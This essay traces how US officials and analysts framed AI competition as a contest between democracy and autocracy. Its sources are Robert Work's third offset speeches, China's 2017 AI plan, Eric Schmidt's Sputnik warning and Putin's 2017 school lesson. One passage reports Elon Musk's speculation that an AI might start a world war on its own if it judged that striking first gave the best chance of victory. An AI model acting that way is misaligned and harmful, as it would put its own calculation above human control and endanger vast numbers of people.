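# Origins of the democracy-versus-autocracy framing in US national security AI discourse, 2017–2022

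## What the framing claims, and what preceded it

The democracy-versus-autocracy framing describes competition in artificial intelligence (AI) as a contest between political systems, in which the winner's form of government is part of what is at stake. On this view, an American lead over China matters not only because the two countries are rivals but also because one is a democracy and the other a one-party state. US officials, commissioners and analysts took up the framing between 2017 and 2022. The 2021 *Final Report* of the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence (NSCAI), a body Congress created in 2018, states it briefly at the front: "The AI competition is also a values competition."

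Four claims make up the framing:

- The race claim: states are competing for the lead in AI, and the lead brings large and lasting power.
- The affinity claim: AI strengthens autocratic rule, or autocracies are better placed to build and use it.
- The stakes claim: the political system of the leading state will shape the kind of government other people live under.
- The coalition claim: democracies should act on AI as a bloc against autocracies.

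The commission's chair and vice chair touched on all four ideas within two paragraphs of their opening letter. A person can hold one and reject another, although readers can easily mistake them for a single idea when they appear so close together. A military planner who believes that the leader in AI will win the next war, but doesn't care how that leader's government came to power, accepts race without stakes. A civil-liberties lawyer who sues a city over its face-recognition cameras may accept affinity without race. The lawyer fears that AI gives the state more power over citizens, but may have no opinion on whether Beijing or Washington has the better laboratories.

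Other pairs of claims can also be held separately. Someone could accept the stakes claim but not the affinity claim, thinking that AI serves every kind of government equally well but that the leading country will spread its own laws and habits along with its products. A finance minister might accept the coalition claim without any view about values, wanting to share the cost of computer chips with friendly democracies, against a rival autocracy, purely to save money.

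Separating the claims matters because evidence for one is not necessarily evidence for another. Proof that a government uses AI to watch its population supports part of the affinity claim but is irrelevant to whether a lead in AI lasts.

### Autocracy, democracy and great-power competition

In ordinary use, a democracy is a state whose people can choose and remove their government in free elections, and an autocracy is one whose people have no such power over the ruler or ruling party. American defence officials more often say "authoritarian" than "autocratic", and mean much the same. They seldom define any of these words. In practice, "authoritarian" refers to China and Russia, and "democracies" to the United States and its allies, so an American partner that is not a democracy has no obvious place in either group.

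"Great-power competition" is the view, revived in US defence policy in the mid-2010s, that rivalry with China and Russia is the central security problem. One of its main champions was Robert Work, a retired Marine colonel who served as deputy secretary of defense from 2014 to 2017. Work (2015), in *Remarks by Defense Deputy Secretary Robert Work*, took his definition of a great power from the political scientist John Mearsheimer: a state that could give the dominant power a hard fight in a full-scale conventional war and whose nuclear deterrent could survive a first strike. The definition does not include elections, parties or rights, so a democratic Russia with the same missiles would also qualify. Work said he wanted a definition based on potential adversaries' capabilities and not necessarily on their intentions.

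*A History of the Third Offset, 2014–2018*, a RAND study (Gentile, Shurkin et al., 2021), describes an Obama administration that at first expected diplomacy and trade to bring China and Russia into the community of liberal democracies. Many officials assumed that the Chinese Communist Party could not sustain an authoritarian system indefinitely. Deputy Defense Secretary Robert Work and others complained that the White House refused until the end of the administration to accept language calling China a potential adversary. By 2018, the Pentagon's National Defense Strategy ranked competition between states above terrorism.

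Before anyone tied a rival's political system to AI, Americans already saw it as a problem that time and engagement would solve.

### The third offset strategy

In Pentagon usage, an "offset" is a way to make up for an enemy's strengths with better technology and new ways of fighting, instead of matching the enemy tank for tank. There had been two earlier offsets by Work's count, both aimed at the Soviet Union. As he told it at a December 2016 event (Brookings, *Investing in the Future of U.S. Defense During a Time of Transition*, 2016), the first began in the 1950s, when President Eisenhower asked how many NATO divisions it would take to deter the Soviet Union with conventional forces. He was told 92, and decided to rely on battlefield nuclear weapons. By the 1970s the Soviet Union had reached nuclear parity, and the threat to use those weapons was no longer credible. The Pentagon turned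 to precision-guided conventional weapons and the networks of sensors and command posts that direct them.

Gentile and colleagues are somewhat cautious about this lineage. Nobody in Eisenhower's time spoke of a "first offset", and since the Warsaw Pact never invaded Western Europe, it is hard to say how well either strategy worked. They add that the story was useful to Work inside the Pentagon whether or not historians would accept it.

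By 2014, China and Russia had guided weapons and battle networks good enough to threaten American ships and aircraft on their way to a war zone. Defense Secretary Chuck Hagel announced a response on 15 November of that year. Military Times' *Hagel launches plan to maintain high-tech military* (2014) quoted the fields he had in mind: robotics, autonomous systems, miniaturisation, big data and advanced manufacturing, including 3-D printing. The list did not mention artificial intelligence by name. AIP's *Defense Secretary Hagel Launches Defense Innovative Initiative* (2014) includes his warning that rival powers "are challenging the world order that American leadership helped build". This comes near the stakes claim, but Hagel was referring to an order among states, and his remedy was military innovation.

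AI moved to the centre over the following year. Work credited much of the shift to the Defense Science Board, a panel of outside experts that advises the Pentagon. Its members told him they believed, but could not prove, that AI and autonomy had reached an inflection point. This led to the idea of putting AI into the battle network. Work liked to explain the term with the British air defences of the Second World War, in which radar and human spotters found the German bombers, underground command posts decided how to respond, and fighters and anti-aircraft guns attacked. AI would speed up each step.

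In the December 2015 speech Work named five building blocks:

- Learning machines would sort intelligence and respond to attacks that come too fast for people, such as missile salvos and cyberattacks.
- Human-machine collaboration would help commanders decide. His model was a 2005 chess tournament in which two amateurs with three personal computers beat both grandmasters and machines.
- Assisted human operations meant wearable electronics and displays for soldiers.
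- Human-machine combat teaming meant crewed and uncrewed vehicles working together, as the Army's Apache helicopters already did with Gray Eagle drones.
- Semi-autonomous weapons would share a network and keep working under electronic and cyber attack.

Robert Work expected the 2017 budget to include roughly $12 billion to $15 billion, a modest sum by Pentagon standards, for wargames, experiments and demonstrations to test whether the five ideas were sound.

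Critics mostly challenged the race claim and the bet on technology. In December 2015 a contributor to Duck of Minerva, an international relations blog, called the fear of losing the technological edge a self-fulfilling prophecy. The contributor argued that the knowledge behind AI is easy to come by and the commercial sector drives it, so an American push would help all sides advance together. Hasik (2018), in *Beyond the Third Offset*, doubted that AI and autonomy would give the United States an enduring advantage. Work partly agreed. He told his audience not to count on a lasting lead, because rivals could buy the same commercial technology, and said he was content to have "fast followers" so long as the United States stayed in front. His position was weaker than the race claim, in which the lead brings lasting power.

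### Work on authoritarian armies

Late in the same speech, Work answered the complaint that the whole strategy was about gadgets by comparing how authoritarian regimes and democracies would use people and machines. He had already quoted General Valery Gerasimov, the chief of the Russian General Staff, who foresaw a fully robotic unit able to conduct military operations independently. Work's hypothesis, as he called it, was that authoritarian regimes see people as the weak link and do not trust them, so they will "naturally gravitate towards totally automated solutions". Democracies, he said, would instead use machines to make their people more effective. He said, in much coarser words, that he expected soldiers who had grown up with technology in a democracy to beat those who had grown up with it under an authoritarian regime.

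Work justified this claim by saying that it was "exactly the way the Soviets conceived of their reconnaissance strike complex", a system that links sensors, command posts and long-range weapons so that an army can hit a target soon after finding it. According to Work, the Soviets had meant to automate theirs completely.

Work repeated the argument in December 2016, in a discussion that Brookings' *Technology and the Third Offset foster innovation* summarises. When the moderator asked about machines that make their own decision to shoot, Work answered that this was more likely under authoritarian governments and gave the Soviet example again. He also spoke of putting AI into the battle network in a way "consistent with your strategic culture".

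One precedent is weak support for a rule about regimes, and Work described this design from memory, with no document to back it. The term "reconnaissance strike complex" does not belong to one side. Earlier in the speech, he had mentioned that it was the Soviet name for America's own precision weapons. A month before, in the Department of Defense's *Reagan Defense Forum* transcript, he had promised that the third offset would produce "the reconnaissance strike complex of the 21st Century".

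The American record also complicates the contrast. Adam Elkus, a doctoral student in computational social science, wrote about Work's plan in *Man, the Machine, and War*, published in War on the Rocks. He recalled that some people during the Cold War had the same fear about US surveillance and strike systems, that pervasive automation would push human control aside, and similar fears about American efforts to automate missile defence. In Work's own examples, two democracies, Israel and the United States, have reason to automate because humans lack the time to respond. He praised Israel's Iron Dome, which automatically selects which incoming rockets to ignore, and said that no human operator could keep up with a determined cyberattack. Work did want to leave the decision to use lethal force to humans, except where a machine has to defend people under attack. That is a real difference of policy,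 but it may not follow from a difference of regime.

Germany is the harder case for Work. A reporter for Breaking Defense, a defence news site, pointed out that imperial Germany invented the small, self-directed assault teams of the First World War, and that Nazi Germany added tanks, radios and aircraft and outmanoeuvred the commanders of democratic France and Britain. A state can crush dissent at home and still trust its junior officers in the field. Minutes after the speech, Work himself had used blitzkrieg as his example of how to combine new machines with human initiative. When asked whether the American advantage in people would last, he declined to promise that it would, and said it would be a problem if rivals learned to let their junior leaders experiment and fail. He prized trust in subordinates, which democracies may well be better at but which is not the same thing as democracy.

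In these speeches, Work uses the form of government to explain how an army will use AI, and therefore who is likely to fight better. He also uses it to explain why the United States needs offsets. In *Remarks by Deputy Secretary Work on Third Offset Strategy*, he told an audience in Brussels in April 2016 that very large standing forces are not right for democracies. He also urged NATO to widen its technological margin, but the reason he gave was to deter Russia. He did not make the core claim of the later framing, that the world would live under a different kind of government if China or Russia took the lead in AI.

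Work saw an autocracy's preference for automation as a military handicap. His version of affinity is therefore also the opposite of the one that spread after 2018 under the name "digital authoritarianism", a government's use of digital technology to monitor and control its population.

He came closest to the later framing when he discussed how competition might change an adversary. At the Reagan forum in November 2015, he said that an authoritarian power that had to copy American methods would have to change its military and ultimately its society, and that war would become less likely. He called this the "value proposition" of the strategy. In December he added that such copying might bring a "more democratic approach inside their armed forces". This is the old hope that China and Russia would liberalise, with military pressure replacing trade as the means. Even here, the purpose is to avoid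 a war, and a freer China is a welcome side effect.

Work left the Pentagon in July 2017, and the name "third offset" faded soon afterwards. Gentile and colleagues found that the strategy had not produced weapons that offset Chinese and Russian ones in its short life. They credited it with helping to make great-power competition respectable, though their account rests heavily on interviews with the people who ran it. Work later became vice chair of the National Security Commission on AI, under Eric Schmidt, the former chief executive of Google. In the commission's 2021 letter, which both men signed, their alarm about an autocracy's use of AI focused on China's surveillance and repression of people at home and, increasingly, abroad.

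## China's 2017 AI plan and how Washington read it

On 20 July 2017, the month Robert Work left the Pentagon, China's State Council, the country's cabinet, released its New Generation Artificial Intelligence Development Plan. Americans had mostly discussed AI in terms of their own military's needs. They now had a document setting out a rival government's ambitions and the dates by which it aimed to achieve them.

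Four specialists, Rogier Creemers, Graham Webster, Paul Triolo and Elsa Kania, translated the whole text into English within two weeks. DigiChina, a project at the think tank New America that translates Chinese digital policy, published their version as *Full Translation* (2017). The 2017 plan is long and uneven, and covers quantum machine learning as well as smart orchards, robots for the polar regions and programming lessons for schoolchildren. Foreign attention went to the timetable, which gives amounts in renminbi (RMB).

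| By | Goal | Core AI industry | Related industries |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | Overall technology and application in step with advanced levels worldwide | Over RMB 150 billion | Over RMB 1 trillion |
| 2025 | Major breakthroughs in basic theory; some technologies and applications at a world-leading level | Over RMB 400 billion | Over RMB 5 trillion |
| 2030 | Theory, technology and applications at world-leading levels; China the world's primary AI innovation centre | Over RMB 1 trillion | Over RMB 10 trillion |

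Ding (2018) pointed out in *Deciphering China's AI Dream*, a study for Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, that the money columns measure gross output. Gross output includes an industry's sales to other businesses as well as to final customers, so it is larger than the industry's contribution to GDP. A market research firm expected the Chinese AI industry to reach about RMB 15 billion in 2017, which made the 2020 target a tenfold increase in three years. It is also unclear which companies count. The best guide Ding found was a 2016 Chinese plan that treated deep learning research, chips, sensors and computer vision as core, and put smart cars, wearable devices and robots in other categories.

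The New Generation Artificial Intelligence Development Plan claimed that China ranked second in the world in scientific papers and patents and led the world in voice and visual recognition. It also acknowledged that China lacked major original results in basic theory, core algorithms, high-end chips, materials and software, and had far too few top researchers.

Triolo and Goodrich (2018), in *From Riding a Wave to Full Steam Ahead*, found that the big Chinese technology companies ran their AI on foreign processors. The national chip fund had invested in only one Chinese maker of graphics processors, which firms use to train AI systems. That company was developing technology for the military that was at least ten years behind the leading products.

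The State Council devoted one paragraph of the plan to civil-military integration. It asked for regular channels between research institutes, universities, companies and the arms industry, for common technical standards, and for AI technology to move in both directions between civilian and military use. It named support for command decisions, "military deduction" (roughly, wargaming) and defence equipment as applications. National defence also appears in several lists of aims elsewhere in the plan. The plan contains no weapons programme or military doctrine, though a government would be unlikely to publish those in a document of this kind.

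### Passages on the political system

Only a few sentences in the plan concern the form of government. Under one of its four basic principles, the State Council told officials to use "the advantages of the socialist system" to concentrate forces on major undertakings, a stock phrase of Chinese planning. This is one half of the affinity claim, that autocracies are better placed to build AI, made here by Beijing. But the plan does not compare China's system with any other, and its next principle, "Market-Dominant", leaves the choice of technical routes largely to companies.

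The plan contains more text supporting the other half of the claim, that AI strengthens autocratic rule. In the opening section, the State Council wrote that AI could "grasp group cognition and psychological changes in a timely manner", would raise the level of "social governance" and would have an "irreplaceable" role in maintaining social stability. In a later section on public safety, it called for video analysis, biometric identification and intelligent police products, and for monitoring platforms to serve community management, criminal investigation and counter-terrorism. It also proposed combining AI with blockchain to build a new social credit system, a scheme for rating people's trustworthiness.

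Some of the plan's language is less sinister than it sounds. The public safety section also covers contaminated food and earthquakes, and "social governance" includes traffic, air pollution and underground utility tunnels. The plan lists privacy violations among the risks of AI and calls for penalties for the abuse of data. But these uses don't readily explain its reference to group psychology. These passages are good evidence of how the Chinese leadership hoped AI would help it control society, but determining whether it did requires evidence about surveillance in practice.

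The plan mentions neither the United States nor democracy. It identifies China's rivals as "the world's major developed countries", all of which it says are drawing up AI strategies and competing for talent and influence over standards. It calls AI "a new focus of international competition" and seeks a first-mover advantage for China, so it plainly makes a version of the race claim, but it doesn't describe the race as one between political systems.

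The plan comes closest to presenting AI as a contest between democracy and autocracy where it proposes spreading Chinese AI and technical standards abroad, especially in countries along the Belt and Road, China's overseas infrastructure programme. That passage does not discuss how those countries govern themselves. The State Council also invited foreign companies to open laboratories in China and promised to work with other countries on common problems such as "robot alienation" and safety supervision.

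### What a plan does in Chinese administration

The State Council attached no overall budget to the plan. Laskai wrote in *Beijing's AI Strategy* (Council on Foreign Relations, August 2017) that the central government often issues such documents to tell ministry and provincial officials the leadership's priorities. The officials then produce their own plans.

The Ministry of Science and Technology leads the plan's implementation office, in which, as Triolo and Goodrich reported, 15 other agencies take part and the People's Liberation Army (PLA) has three organisations. Shanghai, Wuhan and other cities published their own versions of the plan. Much of the State Council's text sets no measurable targets, but the industry ministry turned its share of the plan into specific product targets, which Triolo and Kania translated in DigiChina's *Translation* (2018). By 2020, face recognition was to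 detect more than 97% of faces in complex moving scenes and correctly identify more than 90%, and translation between Chinese and English was to exceed 85% accuracy.

Bureaucratic rivalry also explains some of the plan. Laskai saw it partly as the science ministry's attempt to regain control of high technology from other ministries and the scientific academies. Ding found support for this in the plan itself, which puts its implementation office under the science ministry and leaves out the three other agencies that had shared the job of advancing the AI industry under a 2016 plan. *China's Plan to 'Lead' in AI* (Creemers, Triolo and colleagues, 2017) includes three short essays alongside the translation. In the first, Creemers compared the plan to a list for Santa and thought that some phrases were only there to soothe feelings in a bureaucracy that needs consensus. But he added that drafting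 such a document takes real political capital, and that considerable resources would follow.

Those resources are hard to add up because the government does not publish a total for AI research. The plan directs officials to existing funds, tax breaks and private investors. Ding described "government guidance funds", set up by local governments and state-owned companies, which had invested more than $1 billion in Chinese start-ups. None of the 911 funds had yet made a successful exit from its investments. Triolo and Goodrich thought Chinese companies were very likely spending more on AI research than the state.

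Much of this activity predated the plan. The Wilson Center (2017) had counted two AI-focused plans from central agencies by March of that year, and the city of Tianjin announced a $5 billion AI fund a month before the State Council published the plan. In November 2017 the science ministry named four companies to a "national team", assigning self-driving cars to Baidu, smart cities to Alibaba, medical imaging to Tencent and voice technology to the voice recognition company iFlytek. All four were already working in those areas. Triolo and Goodrich remarked that officials seemed keen to take the credit, and concluded that the government was benefiting from a surge in private development.

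The affinity claim is weaker if companies seeking customers built most of China's AI, because a one-party state's ability to concentrate its forces would then explain less of China's progress than either Beijing or its American critics supposed.

### The debt to the Obama reports

Much of the plan may have come from three reports on AI that the Obama administration published in late 2016. In the Foreign Policy article *China Is Using America’s Own Plan to Dominate the Future of Artificial Intelligence*, Allen and Kania (2017) argued that the Chinese drafters had practically copied these reports. Both governments wanted long-term research funding, cooperation between the state and technology companies, more trained people, and measures against AI's risks and social disruption. Allen and Kania wrote that many specific recommendations were also similar, but they did not set any passages side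 by side.

The four points they did list would suit almost any national technology programme. Ding showed that Chinese planners had been using large state projects and long-term research funding since a 2006 science plan. Their robotics plan came out in April 2016, six months before the first Obama report. Ding treated American influence as a reasonable hypothesis, noting that searches for AI on Baidu jumped when the first report appeared. He also warned of "mirror-imaging", the habit of assuming that another government reacts to events as one's own would. American influence is therefore plausible, but the evidence is circumstantial.

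If Allen and Kania were right, the plan is poor evidence for a contest between political systems, because much of it would have been taken from a democratic government's programme. They offered no American source for the plan's passages on social stability and group psychology.

Allen and Kania mainly criticised Washington. The Trump administration had proposed cutting AI research at the National Science Foundation by 10%, to $175 million, and more than 70 of about 100 posts in the White House science office were vacant. Allen and Kania accepted the race claim and leaned towards half of the affinity claim, because they worried that China might carry out the shared programme better. They wrote that Chinese companies were more willing to work with the military, whereas the AI laboratory DeepMind had made Google promise to keep its research away from military and surveillance uses.

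They suggested that AI could weaken autocrats' hold on power rather than strengthen it, because automation could put many Chinese people out of work and endanger social stability, and perhaps even the survival of the Communist Party.

### The Sputnik comparison

The earliest American readings came from specialists. Kania (2017) made the race claim on 28 July 2017 in *The Dual-Use Dilemma in China's New AI Plan*, which described a three-step agenda to lead the world in a technology that Chinese leaders thought critical to national power, including defence. She added the affinity claim four days later in a DigiChina essay. She wrote that the authorities were already using face recognition to find dissidents as well as criminals, and that the plan would extend automated warning of anything the party perceived as a threat.

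Triolo and Webster, writing in the same collection in August 2017, came closest to the later framing. They expected China's rules for AI to reflect its ideology, and thought it crucial that places such as the United States and the European Union write rules that "reflect their own values". This was a mild version of the stakes claim. They did not make the coalition claim, since they asked each government to work out its own approach and did not propose a bloc.

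Eric Schmidt, who later chaired the National Security Commission on AI, brought the plan to a wider audience. He was then chairman of Alphabet, Google's parent company, and of a board that advised the Pentagon on innovation. On 1 November 2017 he spoke at the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank. According to CNAS's transcript, *Eric Schmidt Keynote Address at the Center for a New American Security* (2017), he said he had read the plan and it was "pretty simple". By his account, the Chinese would have caught up by 2020, would "be better than us" by 2025 and would "dominate the industries of AI" by 2030. He stressed that the Chinese government itself had said this.

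Schmidt's first date is fair to the text, but his second is not, because for 2025 the State Council hoped only that some technologies would reach a world-leading level. The word "us" is also Schmidt's addition. "Dominate" overstates "primary AI innovation center", though perhaps not by much, since the State Council did want China "occupying the commanding heights of AI technology" by 2030.

Schmidt concluded from this that the United States was in a race with China and needed reforms at home. He wanted a national strategy, more money for basic research and visas for foreign scientists, including Iranians. He did not want to adopt Chinese policies and thought Americans should be "more like us". He reminded the audience that Sputnik, the Soviet satellite of 1957, had led to the creation of NASA, and said, "This is that moment." He did not mind whether fear or ambition moved the country to act.

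Defense One's *China Will Surpass US in AI Around 2025, Says Google's Eric Schmidt* (2017) reported that Schmidt disliked the phrase "arms race", partly because AI is not a weapon. The Washington Examiner's *Google: China's military plans to 'dominate' artificial intelligence* misattributed the civilian cabinet's economic plan to the military. At the end of the month, Cohen's (2017) CNN story, *US risks losing artificial intelligence arms race to China and Russia*, used the phrase Schmidt disliked in its headline and credited Robert Work with the Sputnik comparison.

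Work attended Schmidt's talk. Breaking Defense's *Our Artificial Intelligence 'Sputnik Moment' Is Now* (2017) quoted him as saying that he had pictured Nikita Khrushchev banging his shoe at the United Nations and saying "We will bury you". Work had merged two occasions. Khrushchev made the boast in 1956, and he meant that communism would outlive capitalism. Hearing about a Chinese industrial plan had therefore reminded Work of a remark about political systems.

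His proposals, though, were as practical as Schmidt's. Promising AI students would get a free education and in return join a reserve corps that the government could call on. He also doubted that the comparison the headline attributed to him was useful. When reporters asked whether America would make such an effort without a shock, he answered, "If we wait for the Sputnik moment, we will be too far behind."

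Chinese scholars had made the Sputnik comparison first. In March 2016 AlphaGo, a Google DeepMind program, beat the South Korean champion Lee Sedol at Go, a board game invented in China. Ding reported that two professors who advised on the 2017 plan called the match a "Sputnik moment" for the Chinese government, meaning that the West had moved ahead and China had to catch up. The Chinese military had also reacted to the United States, revising its modernisation plans to invest more in AI after the Pentagon announced the third offset in 2014. The offset therefore helped to push China towards AI, and China's plan then alarmed the offset's main champion, in the self-fulfilling pattern that the Duck of Minerva contributor had warned of.

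The strongest alarm was about China's military use of AI. *Battlefield Singularity* (Kania 2017), a CNAS report published that November, examined how China meant to develop AI for its armed forces. Its opening pages present the American research strategy of 2016, the Chinese plan and a remark by Vladimir Putin as moves in one "unfolding competition". In Ding's summary of the argument, the PLA regarded AI as a "trump card" that could transform warfare, but its thinking had not yet settled. He added that Chinese academic writing on the subject was largely abstract, and that most of it referred to or focused on DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency. Drone swarms and smarter missiles might also serve fairly limited aims, such as countering American forces in the western Pacific and protecting China's nuclear deterrent. This is a claim about a race, made with considerable uncertainty, and it does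 not depend on China being an autocracy.

By December, American writers were expressing much less uncertainty about the plan. Gregory Allen, in *China's Artificial Intelligence Strategy Poses a Credible Threat to U.S. Tech Leadership* (2017), wrote that Beijing had announced it would lead the world in AI by 2025, though the plan's date for such general leadership was 2030. CNAS's *China Is On a Whole-of-Nation Push for AI* (2017) called the matter the "latest round of great-power competition", placing the plan within the Pentagon's existing doctrine. The idea also reached the White House. Ding mentions a National Security Council memo for President Trump, mainly about 5G networks, that referred to China winning the "algorithm battles".

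China's political system entered the Sputnik comparison a little later. Ignatius (2018), in *China's application of AI should be a Sputnik moment for the U.S.*, a Washington Post column, credited China's progress to a "top-down command economy" that could direct money and its best minds to AI. This is the affinity claim again, in the version most favorable to central planning. Schmidt had gone further by August 2020, when Vanian (2020), writing in Fortune, reported his warning that Chinese leadership in AI could bring "high-tech authoritarianism" worldwide, which is the stakes claim. He still wanted the government to spend more on research, much as he had three years earlier.

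### Dominance or industrial policy

Readers who saw the plan as a bid for dominance could cite its text. The State Council wanted to "firmly seize the strategic initiative" in international competition. It tied AI to national power and to the "great rejuvenation of the Chinese nation", and it encouraged Chinese companies to buy foreign ones.

Creemers thought it a mistake to see the plan merely as a "ploy for world domination". In his account, Chinese planners start with what the party defines as the main problem of the age and work down to smaller ones. At that time, the party defined the main problem as the gap between the nation's material needs and its productivity. He believed the planners had in mind the cost of caring for an ageing population, city transport and holding local officials accountable.

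The text supports him too. The opening section dwells on ageing, on environmental limits and on an "arduous" economic restructuring, and the headline numbers are all sales figures. Ding called economic benefit the "primary, immediate driving force". The accounting firm PwC had estimated that AI could add 26% to China's GDP, more than any other country stood to gain. (Work cited the same percentage to Breaking Defense as a Chinese estimate.)

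Both readings can be true, since a government may want growth partly for the power it brings. But the industrial reading explains far more of the document, including its mention of orchards. The dominance reading relies on the statements of purpose at the front and on a view of the Communist Party that comes from outside the document. That view may be sound, and Ding conceded that the most sensitive military work would not be public.

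In 2018 Ding tried to measure how far China was from its goal of leading in AI. His AI Potential Index is the unweighted average of a country's shares of the world's capacity in hardware, data, research and commercial activity.

| | Hardware | Data | Research | Commercial | Index |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| China | 5.8 | 20.0 | 16.8 | 25.9 | 17 |
| United States | 46.2 | 5.5 | 37.3 | 41.1 | 33 |

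On this count, China had about half the American capacity and led only in data. Some people in the industry argued that data would decide everything, so Ding calculated how heavily it would have to be weighted for China to match the United States. He put the answer at over four times the weight of each other factor, though his own figures give slightly more than five. He admitted that the measures are rough. For example, he used the number of mobile phone users to measure data, and half of the hardware score depends on the funding of a few makers of one kind of chip. Even so, small corrections would not close the gap, which fits poorly with the talk in Washington that the American lead was about to vanish.

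Yet near the end of the same sceptical study, Ding wrote that China's development of AI could offer a model of "robust authoritarianism" that might appeal to other nations. In the next sentence, he allowed that China might also contribute to peaceful governance and ethical norms for AI.

### What would count as meeting the 2025 goals

According to Schmidt, the plan called for China to be ahead of the United States by 2025. According to Allen, it called for China to lead the world by then. The State Council's actual goal for 2025 was for only "some technologies and applications" to reach a world-leading level. It also claimed in the plan that China already led the world in voice and visual recognition, so by its own account China had met that goal by 2017.

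The output target of RMB 400 billion, though it looks firmer, depends on what counts as the core AI industry, which the plan does not define. A maker of smart cars, for example, could be included or left out. The State Council also wanted the first AI laws and ethical norms in place by 2025, along with some ability to assess the safety of AI systems. A government can do much of this by publishing documents.

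"Major breakthroughs in basic theories" is the most demanding of the plan's goals for 2025. China could build a very large AI industry with excellent products and still miss it. Basic theory was the first weakness the drafters admitted in 2017, and Triolo and Goodrich judged in 2018 that Chinese researchers in this area still lagged well behind the leading American laboratories.

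## Putin's remark that the leader in AI will rule the world

On 1 September 2017, six weeks after China's State Council released its 2017 AI plan, President Vladimir Putin told an audience of Russian schoolchildren that whoever led in artificial intelligence would rule the world. He spoke about power and did not mention forms of government. American writers soon began quoting him alongside the Chinese plan.

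### The lesson in Yaroslavl

Putin taught a lesson from Yaroslavl, northeast of Moscow, on 1 September 2017, Russia's "day of knowledge", when pupils often have a general lesson on values. He visited a school every year on that date, but this time he taught the lesson himself, according to *Putin lectures Russian schoolchildren* (Sherwin, 2017), a report for the German broadcaster DW. *'Whoever leads in AI will rule the world'*, a story from Russia's state-funded broadcaster RT, put the audience at more than a million people in 16,000 schools. The lesson was part of a visit to a careers forum. RIA News' *President of Russia* (2017) reported that large Russian enterprises, including the space agency Roskosmos and the nuclear company Rosatom, would help talented pupils choose their future work.

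Putin's opening remarks, which the Kremlin's *National open lesson Russia Focused on the Future* (2017) gives in English, were about competition and did not mention AI. He told the pupils that some countries had far more people than Russia, and that some had much more effective technology and "modern administrative tools". He said Russia would need "qualitatively new advances" to maintain its sovereignty, and added that he meant competitors, not enemies.

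AI came up later in the 45-minute lesson, which also covered space, medicine and the human brain. Putin called AI the future of all humankind and said it brings "colossal opportunities" and threats that are difficult to predict. He then said, in RT's translation, that whoever took the lead in AI would become "the ruler of the world".

Putin immediately added that such dominance would be bad. Associated Press' *Putin* (2017) gives his words as "it would be strongly undesirable if someone wins a monopolist position", while GantNews reports that he hoped to keep a monopoly out of any particular "pair of hands". He promised that if Russia became the leader in AI, it would share its know-how with the entire world, as it already did with nuclear technology.

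Putin's promise to share AI as Russia shares nuclear technology is less generous than it sounds. Russia shares that technology largely by selling power stations, and a country that buys a reactor from Rosatom does not become Russia's equal in nuclear engineering. Still, his audience in Yaroslavl would have heard a warning about monopoly and an offer to share, and most people who later quoted the remark left out both.

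Putin also predicted that drones would do the fighting in future wars, The Moscow Times reported, and that a side whose drones had been destroyed would have "no other choice but to surrender". He said Russia had to start work at once if it did not want to wait at the back of the line.

### The remark and the four claims

Putin made a very strong version of the race claim, that leading in AI brings total power, but the word "whoever" left open what kind of leader he meant. On the day of the lesson, AIwire's *Putin* (2017) pointed out that it could presumably be a company, a country or a region such as the European Union. Many reporters specified a country. GantNews wrote that "the country that takes the lead" would rule, and Firstpost ran the headline *Country to lead the development of Artificial Intelligence will dominate the world*.

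Putin did not say that AI suits strong rulers or that strong rulers are good at building it. If anything, his opening remarks suggest the opposite, since he admitted that other countries had better technology and administrative methods.

The stakes claim is harder to rule out, because a ruler of the world would presumably govern people. But Putin's remark applied to whichever country led in AI, and his objection to a monopoly in anyone's hands was about concentrated power, not a rival's system of government.

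As for the coalition claim, he proposed the reverse. He offered to share AI with everybody, and he did not name any bloc.

### Press coverage and Elon Musk's reply

The first reports were fairly complete. The Associated Press included Putin's comments on monopoly and sharing in its story that day. On 4 September, in *Vladimir Putin Says Whoever Leads in Artificial Intelligence Will Rule the World*, Meyer (2017) wrote in Fortune that "more excitable outlets" had turned the remark into a Russian plan to take over the world. Meyer thought the warning about monopoly resembled the fears of Nick Bostrom, an Oxford philosopher, and Elon Musk, the head of Tesla and SpaceX. Both worried that AI might improve so fast that one project would leave all others behind and give its owner, or the AI itself, enormous power.

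Musk replied on Twitter the same day, after sharing an article about the remark. He wrote that "China, Russia, soon all countries" with strong computer science would compete, and that this competition was the most likely cause of a third world war. In a second post he added that an AI, rather than a national leader, might start the war if it calculated that striking first gave the best chance of victory. Musk accepted the idea of an AI race but saw the danger in the competition itself, and he did not distinguish between democracies and autocracies. His list would in time include the United States, Britain and France.

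But he did put China and Russia side by side, and so did others. Firstpost reported Putin's words in the same story as Chinese science minister Wan Gang's announcement of new AI research projects. That month WIRED's *AI Fuels New Global Arms Race* (2017), an article on the superpowers, opened with the Russian lesson, which it described as "tips on planetary domination". It quoted the sentences about the future of humankind and the ruler of the world but left out the one between them, about threats. Kania's report on the Chinese military and CNN's arms-race story also paired the two countries in November.

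In May 2018, *Artificial Intelligence, International Competition, and the Balance of Power*, an article in the Texas National Security Review, opened with the claim that Putin's remark had moved AI out of the laboratories and "the basement of the Pentagon" and into the centre of world affairs. This gives him too much credit, because Robert Work had been making speeches about AI and great powers since 2015, and the Chinese plan was already available in English when Putin spoke. The article restored his warning about threats but ended its opening quotation at "the ruler of the world".

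### How the remark came to support the framing

None of these writers needed to mention political systems, because their readers knew the remark was Putin's. When he told schoolchildren that the leader in AI would rule the world, it sounded like a threat, but from a German chancellor it would have sounded like an odd way to encourage them to become engineers. Yet the belief itself is no more autocratic than Eric Schmidt's warning, two months later, about Chinese dominance.

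It is reasonable to take the speaker into account. If AI does bring the power to rule the world, people have good reason to care whether the person who gets it has to face free elections. But Putin said only that the leader in AI would rule the world, so this argument depends on what readers already know about him. It also depends on Russia having some chance of taking the lead.

Pairing Putin's remark with China's AI plan obscured the fact that Russia had very little AI industry. China had a large industry and a timetable, but its plan didn't talk about ruling the world. A reader who saw the two together could easily combine Russia's ambition with China's resources, which made a stronger case than either country did alone.

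### Russia's position in AI

Within days of the remark, Quartz observed that Russia had little presence in mainstream AI research. Putin signed a national AI strategy two years later, on 10 October 2019. The Kremlin's *On the Development of Artificial Intelligence in the Russian Federation* (2019) claimed "considerable potential" for international leadership. It mostly cited evidence from outside AI: Russian teams' victories in school and student Olympiads, and a place in the world's top ten for publications in physics, mathematics and chemistry.

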